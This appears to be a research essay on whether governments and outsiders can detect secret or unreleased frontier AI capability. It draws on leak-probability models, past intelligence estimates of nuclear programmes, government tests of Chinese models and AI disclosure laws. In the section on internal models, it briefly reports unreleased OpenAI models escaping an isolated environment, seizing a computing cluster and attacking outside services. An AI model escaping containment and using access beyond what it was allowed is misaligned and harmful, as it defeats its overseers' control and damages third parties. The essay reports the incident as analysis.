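Here (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one person does, and the exponential converts that yearly rate into a chance over the whole period.

This formula applies when *N* stays the same. For a group whose size changes, the original paper implied that the chance of exposure could fall as the people who knew the secret died. That makes no sense, since an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error by adding up the risk over time.

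Grimes's most cautious estimate of *p* is 4.09 in a million. With 5,000 people, the chance of a leak in any one year is about 2%, and over five years:

1 − exp(−5 × 0.0202) ≈ 10%

With 125,000 people, nearly as many as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, the yearly chance is about 40%, and over five years:

1 − exp(−5 × 0.400) ≈ 86%

To keep the five-year chance below 5%, no more than about 2,500 people could know.

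These results are less precise than they look, because Grimes estimated *p* from only three scandals. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that. The first two cases gave about 4 in a million, but the FBI case gave 245 in a million. At that rate, a secret kept by 5,000 people has a 97% chance of coming out within five years, instead of 10%.

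Grimes also counted everyone who might have known. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, *p* would be 30 times higher. But his sample contains only secrets that came out, which biases his estimate of *p* upward. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought his generous headcounts more than made up for the biased sample.

The formula's result depends on the unit of time, a flaw that matters for large groups. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), gives *p* per week instead of per year. For 125,000 people over five years, the weekly version gives about a 92% chance of exposure.

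The yearly formula also fits some older secrets poorly. It gives a 71% chance of exposure for the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people over three years, and 61% for Iraq's nuclear programme, with 27,000 people over nine years. Neither programme became public through an insider in that time. If the formula were right, the chance of both staying secret would be about one in nine. Insiders probably did not expose them because most of the workers did not know what they were building, and because the United States was at war and Iraq was a dictatorship.

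The main limitation of Grimes's model for a rival government is that it covers only leaks to the public. Spies report in private, so a secret can seem safe long after a rival has it, as the Manhattan Project's did while Soviet agents were copying its designs. Intelligence services also seek out employees who need money or have doubts about their work, and they may need only one.

### How many people would know?

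The table gives rough guesses for a single AI project with about 100,000 H100s. The lowest figure for researchers is about the number of people DeepSeek credited in its V3 paper.

| Group | People | What most of them would know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 200–2,000 | What the models can do, and some of the methods |
| Managers, officials and security staff | 100–1,000 | The purpose and the main results |
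| Builders | 1,000–5,000 | That a large data centre exists |
| Operators | 100–500 | How many chips it has and how busy they are |
| Staff at suppliers, shippers and power companies | 1,000–10,000 | The size of an order or a power connection |

Between 2,400 and 18,500 people would know something about the project, but only 300 to 3,000 of them would know how good the models were. With Grimes's lowest *p*, the chance that somebody reveals the project's existence within five years is between 5% and 31%, and the chance that somebody reveals its capability is about 1% to 6%. The true figures could be far higher, for the reasons above, but capability should still be easier to keep secret because fewer people would know it.

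Former staff add to the risk. If 15% of a 1,000-person team leaves each year and the employer replaces them, after five years 750 former staff will also know at least part of the secret, and some of them will work for competitors.

AI agents that do research could greatly reduce the number of people who know how capable the models are. Suppose agents allow 200 researchers to do the work of 2,000. At the top of the range, the number of people who know falls from 3,000 to 1,200, and the five-year chance of a leak about capability falls from 6% to about 2%. The chance that somebody reveals the project's existence falls only from 31% to 28%, because people still have to do the construction and deliver the electrical equipment. Agents also need chips to run on, so a project that relies on them heavily may need more builders and suppliers.

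A smaller team has a drawback for secrecy, because each remaining researcher would know more and be a more valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service. The AI agents' work would also leave detailed logs, and a hacker who copied them could learn more than any one employee could remember.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders exposed all three scandals that Grimes used, but in two of them the warnings went unheeded for years. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI whistleblower, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the problems became public. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. An AI company's managers could likewise hear about a problem long before outsiders did.

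California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to their superiors. This helps when a hidden model is dangerous, but it gives much less protection to an employee who tells a newspaper that a model is two years ahead of what the public believes, because being ahead is not in itself a danger or an offence. Most of the builders and suppliers in the table would not qualify for protection.

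Workers in classified programmes risk more by going to the press. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

In a state without a free press or independent courts, a whistleblower may have nobody safe to tell. The Soviet Union used prisoners to mine uranium for its bomb and to construct the building for its first plutonium reactor. Holloway writes that very few of the prisoners in the mines went free, even after serving their sentences. The secrecy worked. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that in the late 1940s the United States knew very little about Soviet progress, and that its estimates of when the first bomb would be ready varied widely. It knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first test in August 1953.

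Closed states do leak, though. Defectors revealed Biopreparat's secrets, and people who knew about the lithography machine in Shenzhen described it to Reuters within a year of its completion. But a foreign government cannot count on somebody taking that risk in time.

### What a human source is worth

In March 2026, Thomas Mulligan argued in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that AI will make human spies more important. Mulligan is a researcher at the RAND Corporation who previously recruited and managed foreign agents as a CIA case officer. The views are his own, not the agency's.

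Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that technical spying is getting cheaper. Anyone can now buy sharp satellite images and analyse them with AI, so these images give a government less advantage over its rivals, whereas a well-placed human source remains rare. AI will also produce convincing fakes. A government could generate ten false phone calls for every real one worth hearing, and an eavesdropper might be unable to tell them apart, but an insider could. If AI makes electronic messages less secure, old methods of passing information by hand will also become more useful.

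According to Mulligan, a person may be the only source for some secrets, such as leaders' intentions and data on computers with no outside connection. He also thinks many AI workers are conflicted about their work. Some might help a foreign government because they want its side to win, others because they fear what AI could do to everyone.

Mulligan makes a good case that a source inside an AI laboratory would be valuable, but not that such sources will be easy to find. He expects cameras, face recognition and small drones to make it much harder for intelligence officers to meet their sources, and this surveillance would presumably work best in a closed state, where a source is most needed. He worries that officers without training in AI would not recognise an important remark. He also concedes that human spying as a whole becomes less valuable as fewer people have access to secrets, which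 would happen if AI agents took over most of the research.

AI also makes it easier to invent a source's story. According to Mulligan, an official with a plausible job title could use a language model to produce a steady supply of false reports and sell them. In the 1940s, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, feared that the British had planted the reports about their bomb, and Soviet physicists used calculations and experiments to check everything in Klaus Fuchs's description of the American one. But an agency that hears of a remarkable model in a foreign laboratory may have nothing to test, and if it believes an invented report, its government could sabotage a programme that was never ahead.

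## How well do intelligence services judge what they cannot see?

Intelligence agencies have missed real weapons programmes and raised alarms about ones that did not exist. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because governments have opened many of the old files and historians can now check the agencies' judgements against the facts. This evidence is the best available guide to how well agencies would judge a rival's AI.

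### Four years out on the Soviet bomb

Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, the CIA circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for such a test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 analysts expected a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely and mid-1950 the earliest possible date, so their forecast had become more precise but less accurate. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date after the test, three days before President Truman announced that it had happened.

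Soviet secrecy kept the analysts from following the research itself, so they relied on uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western governments were buying up foreign supplies. The analysts then used the American project as a timetable, assuming in 1947 that Soviet scientists were at the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would continue at the same speed. They made no allowance for the help that Soviet scientists got from spies, or from knowing that a bomb could work.

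The CIA had better evidence but set it aside. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. It was soon shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. There was no known non-nuclear use for that much calcium of such purity, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts worked out that this would suit two large plutonium reactors, then concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size. By then Soviet miners were digging usable ore that the old surveys had missed in the Urals.

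British intelligence's forecast of January 1951 was closer, but it relied on the same reasoning about uranium. Other Americans were further off. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recalls that Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years. Houghton blames poor organisation for the intelligence failure. As Jackson summarises the argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves had controlled all atomic intelligence on Germany during the war, with very good results, but nobody had the same authority over the work on the Soviet Union. The office responsible for the CIA's forecast wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

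### Missiles and weapons that were not there

A decade later, Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped push American officials into the opposite mistake of fearing a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960 and settled the matter. In September 1961 a new national estimate lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high, but not by enough to matter much.

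The missile gap is famous partly because it was an unusual case of overestimating Soviet forces. The American nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that officials had expected the gap for only about three years, and then underestimated for much longer how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

The worst recent overestimate concerned Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion of 2003, American inspectors found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of the other weapons. One piece of evidence had been an order for high-strength aluminium tubes. The agencies had correctly identified the purchase but disagreed about its purpose. Most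 thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

Iraq made the mistake easier. It had deceived inspectors before 1991, and afterwards it stayed deliberately vague about its weapons, probably to deter Iran. Politics also played a part. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, as saying that Democrats in Congress, not the White House, had asked for the 2002 estimate. Only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before they voted on the war.

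### Do agencies guess too high or too low?

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to answer this question for nuclear programmes in a 2014 study. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery said in 2010 that the United States had overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

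Montgomery and Mount blame intelligence errors mainly on analysts' tendency to reach conclusions that suited their government's existing policy, although the agencies' culture and organisation also contributed. Montgomery's example was North Korea. In the 1990s, when Washington was negotiating with it, analysts expected it to make a few plutonium bombs. After relations soured in the early 2000s, they warned of a secret uranium programme as well. Montgomery said this warning was dubious, but a few months later North Korea revealed its centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. A count of past errors can therefore change when new evidence appears, and a warning that suits a government may still be correct.

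Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from declassified files. He wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, he wrote, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards Iraq in 2002 as a major exception that people remember because inquiries and journalists investigate failures and ignore routine successes.

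*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) supports the more favourable view. It examines nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. The assessments went from mostly wrong to mostly right over the period, which the study attributes to analysts learning from their mistakes.

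These studies disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount judged the American record on each country, so one long-running error could decide a country's score. The others scored individual documents, and a correct statement that a country was not building a bomb counted as a success. Most countries never try to build one. If nine in ten of the countries an agency studied had no weapons programme, an analyst who always wrote "no programme" would be right 90% of the time and miss every real one. Many judgements also cannot be scored. As a CIA article points out, analysts often predict how a foreign government would react to something the United States then never does.

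Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on large, complex programmes and on those that imported a lot of equipment, and better where international inspectors had stricter rights. His *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina, found that knowing more about a government's intentions did not in itself make estimates more accurate. It also found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. Many officials already describe AI as an arms race, so on this evidence agencies may be more likely to overrate a rival than to miss it.

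### Why capability is harder to judge than hardware

In August 1964 the CIA correctly concluded from photographs that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site that would be ready within two months. But it thought China would not have enough material for a bomb until mid-1965, because it expected the material to come from a small plutonium reactor, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*. The bomb China tested that October used enriched uranium, and the photographs had not revealed that China had produced it.

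An analyst judging a rival's AI faces the same difficulty with four main kinds of evidence. One is chip counts, which show how much computing power a laboratory could use but not how well it uses it. If methods improve two- to sixfold a year, a laboratory whose methods are a year ahead could match a rival with two to six times as many chips. An analyst could therefore repeat the mistake about Soviet uranium by dismissing a report of a remarkable Chinese model on the grounds that China has too few chips to train it.

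Research papers describe work that may be a year old, and employers decide which results their staff can publish. A released model is much better evidence because anyone can test it, but it shows only the minimum its developer can do, so people who rely on released models will tend to underrate a secretive laboratory. A human source may know about an unreleased model, but may also repeat a boast from the laboratory's managers, which can lead people to overrate the laboratory. Combining these sources doesn't reliably cancel out their errors.

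Agencies can reduce the risk by comparing different kinds of evidence, but they also need to say what they still do not know. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, drew on nearly 400 declassified American estimates and argued that analysts should try to measure uncertainty instead of eliminating it. The forecast of the Soviet bomb, for example, gave a "most probable" date and an earliest one, but readers could not tell whether the chance of a bomb in 1950 was one in five or one in a thousand. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them "overwhelmingly overconfident" in their own judgments.

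### How governments test foreign models

The US government now tests Chinese models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's duties include assessing rivals' AI systems and the state of international competition.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had examined, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published scores had suggested it was level with American models only two months old. CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and chose them before seeing the results.

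To combine the tests, CAISI treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The model has an ability *θ*, the task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times better odds. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

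The models' scores differed much more on tests that the developers had not seen. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. A developer may have tuned its model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, and an easy test can't separate two models that both get nearly full marks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claims that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind, but this is hard to interpret because a 3% gap could represent a few weeks of progress on a hard test and a year on an easy one.

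In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a test on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on about 20. The institutes called their results preliminary because they had been able to run only a few tests.

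Some American analysts want faster results. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu. The report puts Chinese AI three to 12 months behind American AI. Three days would suit a check for obvious dangers, but experience with Kimi K3 suggests that it is too short to measure reliably how far ahead or behind a model is.

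These tests are much better at detecting exaggeration than understatement. CAISI could show that DeepSeek's published scores overstated its model's performance, but it could not test anything DeepSeek had kept private. CAISI's eight-month figure compares only released models, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller.

### The CIA and the American laboratories

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI with leading American AI companies (Stan, 2026, *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*). A new CIA unit tells the firms where China is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to steal. Two officials, one retired, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients. The Post could not confirm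 which firms took part or how detailed the briefings were. The briefings appear to break a long-standing rule against giving foreign trade secrets to American companies for commercial advantage (Political Wire, 2026, *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies*).

The arrangement could improve the CIA's own judgement if the companies share information in return. An engineer who has trained a frontier model could tell at once whether a reported Chinese result was plausible, much as physicists who had worked on the American bomb could interpret photographs of Iraq's magnets. But these engineers' employers have an interest in the answer, since a laboratory that wants looser rules or government contracts benefits if officials think China is close behind. A company that suddenly changed its research plans after a briefing might also reveal to China what the CIA had learned.

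China's foreign ministry said it was "gravely concerned" and accused American intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets. This reaction is little help in judging the quality of the CIA's information, because the ministry would probably have said the same if the briefings had contained only published news.

Much less is public about how China judges American AI. The subjects of the CIA's briefings suggest that Chinese agencies are trying to obtain American technology, from which they would also learn how advanced it is. Chinese engineers can study American products and papers, and Chinese media follow American assessments closely. Huxiu's headline presented the CNAS report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground, while the translator's introduction warned that the report reflected a confrontational way of thinking. None of this shows what Chinese intelligence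 services tell their leaders about unreleased American models.

Other proposals would have the United States monitor computing power without another country's cooperation. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that intelligence agencies develop such "unilateral" monitoring and collect more intelligence on foreign AI development. Its report also recommended giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, less than 1% of the $9 billion that the White House wanted for the intelligence agencies' AI chips. Monitoring from outside would have to draw on the satellite images, power estimates and chip records that private researchers already use, along with secret sources they lack. Like those researchers' methods, it would reveal more about a programme's size than about its models.

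### What silence is worth

Suppose an agency has spent a year looking for a secret AI programme in some country and found nothing. How much this should reassure it depends on how likely it was to find a programme if one existed, as an invented example shows.

Before the search, analysts think there is a 10% chance that the programme exists. If it does, they have a 70% chance of noticing it within a year. If it does not, there is a 5% chance that something innocent, such as a new cloud-computing centre, sets off a false alarm.

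Imagine 1,000 countries in this position. In 100 of them the programme is real, and the analysts notice 70 and miss 30. In the other 900 they raise 45 false alarms and correctly see nothing in 855. The chance that a programme exists is then

after silence: 30 ÷ (30 + 855) ≈ 3%

after an alarm: 70 ÷ (70 + 45) ≈ 61%

A year without an alarm cuts the probability of a hidden programme by about two-thirds. After an alarm, a programme is more likely than not, but nearly four in ten alarms are false, so an alarm is a poor basis for sabotage or a missile strike.

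Both results get worse if the programme is good at hiding:

| Chance of noticing a real programme | Probability after silence | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 61% |
| 40% | 7% | 47% |
| 20% | 9% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If the chance of detecting a real programme is 20%, a year without an alarm barely changes the analysts' opinion, and an alarm is more likely to be false than true. Two alarms from independent sources would raise the probability that a programme exists to 64%, but two reports from the same official count as one. If the chance of detection is only 5%, a real programme sets off alarms no more often than an innocent country does, so the search is worthless.

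In practice analysts do not know which row of the table applies to them. If they believe they would notice 70% of programmes but would really notice only 20%, they will put the risk at 3% after a year in which they notice nothing, when it should be 9%. British intelligence made this kind of mistake about India. In 1969 it promised ministers at least six months' warning of a nuclear test, although it acknowledged that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret. India exploded a device in May 1974 without British intelligence having given the promised warning.

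Careless programmes also tend to be found first, so those still hidden are more likely to be careful ones. Suppose half of all secret programmes are careless, with a 70% chance of discovery in a year, and half are careful, with a 20% chance. After a year, about 73% of the programmes still hidden would be careful ones. An agency that kept searching in the same way would therefore find a smaller share of the remaining programmes in the second year than it found of the original group in the first.

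## How much can a firm keep from view?

Anyone can look up many of the data centres that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, but few people outside those firms have tried their newest models. Before any public release, a developer's staff can use a model to write code, run experiments and prepare data for its successor. This internal deployment involves no launch or published prices, and outsiders can't tell from a data centre's heat whether its chips are running a secret model or serving paying customers.

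### Months ahead of the public

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model, and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, so for several months the public judged OpenAI by a model less capable than its best. In 2025 OpenAI announced its mathematics results quickly but did not release the model that produced them.

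Outsiders have learned about some internal models by accident. In July 2025, a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, as Delaney and Acharya recount. A year later, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated computing environment inside the company. According to the Institute for Progress, they took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most internal models do nothing this noticeable, so these cases can't show how long the usual delay is.

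### What OpenAI's loss figures revealed

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, information that AI firms normally keep to themselves. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

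loss = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of about 47%.

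In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss OpenAI had measured on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model on OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this model had a lower loss than anything OpenAI had released. He also notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

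Outsiders could not have seen this change in the test scores of released models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. Scores rose at about 15 points a year both before and after December 2025, although each score is uncertain by two points or more. On 5 December 2026 METR suggested why the loss had broken its trend while the capability indexes had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

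Capability can also rise without a fall in loss. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. A rival who had stolen only the loss figures would have badly underestimated o3.

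Independent researchers could study pretraining, but only with public methods and far fewer chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with recipes and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and they could not test any method that OpenAI had kept secret.

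There were some public hints of the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the discussion site LessWrong, argues that it matches what was already common knowledge. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a forthcoming model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then used a backlog of ideas and chips. The explanation is plausible, but gw offered it after seeing the chart. Before the chart appeared, a listener had no good way to tell Brockman's remark from ordinary promotion. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as some evidence, at last, from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

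An attentive outsider could therefore have guessed by spring that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, but not by how much. The size of the improvement stayed private for about nine months, until OpenAI chose to publish it. It is still somewhat uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data.

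### Differing accounts of faster research

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a confidential version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but readers of the public report could easily have thought the speed-up was smaller than the company's own staff believed.

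METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. METR's evidence included scores for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that these scores made a real difference. Someone who saw only the public models could have believed that Anthropic had made one large jump and then continued at its old pace.

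Another blogger disagrees. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by pointing out that Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's public scores. OpenAI sped up similarly in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same gain later. If so, the public scores already showed the acceleration, and the internal data only made outsiders more certain of it.

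Faster progress also means that an ordinary release delay hides more, even if a firm becomes no more secretive. If its models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index and it releases each one after six months of internal use, its public models are seven or eight points behind its internal ones. If its models improve twice as fast, the same delay hides 15 points.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave two accounts of its progress within about two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. It said its internal capability index had risen steadily and that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November,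 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

Both accounts could be honest. The laboratory released more models between the two, and an AI system can help with every new model without making progress faster than before. The October report also drew on measurements, while a person being interviewed may exaggerate out of enthusiasm. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the index is internal. A rival that relied on only one account might have misjudged Google's research, underrating it from the October report or overrating it from the interview.

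### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The firms said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect a newer set of standards called post-quantum cryptography.

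The firms had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The next day the Financial Times linked these discoveries to unreleased models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. A senior British official, whose agency the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

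Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings on encryption flaws. They did not name an affected algorithm, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes how the government's messages differed in tone. Three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

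The firms have strong reason to withhold the methods, since criminals and foreign spies could use them before everyone has switched to the newer standards. But outsiders cannot tell how long the firms have had models this capable. Their only practical clue is that both firms have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The findings became public partly because they put other people at risk. The government could not persuade banks and software companies to replace their cryptography without telling them why. An equally impressive discovery about how to train AI models would have given officials no reason to warn anyone, and the firm that made it could have said nothing.

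### Which disclosure rules reach an unreleased model?

Most disclosure rules for AI concern safety, and many apply only when a developer releases a model. The table lists the main duties.

| Rule | Duty | Does it reach an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Yes, but the framework describes procedures and not the model's abilities |
| California SB 53 | Publish a report on each new model | No, because making the model available to others triggers the duty |
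| California SB 53 | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes, but confidentially |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes, if the event meets a narrow definition |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes, with similar limits |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 | Probably, if the developer's safety framework covers internal use |
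| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of very large models | Sometimes, but the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market |
| EU code of practice | Give the Commission a safety report on each of the most advanced models | Not necessarily, because the report is due when the model goes on the market |
| US voluntary framework | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Only if the developer plans a release |

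The American state laws cover internal models mainly through the safety frameworks, which describe how a firm would handle a dangerous model but don't disclose whether it has one. IFP notes that neither California nor New York requires disclosures specific to AI that automates AI research. It also says neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July 2026 incident, in which unreleased models attacked other companies.

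California's confidential summaries come closest to revealing what a firm has kept internal, but the firm writes them itself, and they cover catastrophic risk rather than capability. A firm with a model two years ahead of what the public expects could honestly judge the danger to be low and report little about how strong the model is.

New York's law will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for a firm with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a firm follows its framework for internal models, which readers of the framework cannot do.

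Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that plans to sell a very large model may have to tell the Commission about it during training, well before customers hear of it. The rules are less clear for a model that a firm intends to keep for its own staff. Under the Act's introductory text, models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but the most advanced models should always be covered. The voluntary code of practice calls for some evaluation during development, but the main report goes to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may still learn nothing about the model.

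The US voluntary framework comes from an executive order of June 2026, which disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Even so, the framework gives officials access to models shortly before release, and a firm that never plans to release a model has no date from which to count the 30 days. In early November the administration was also refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

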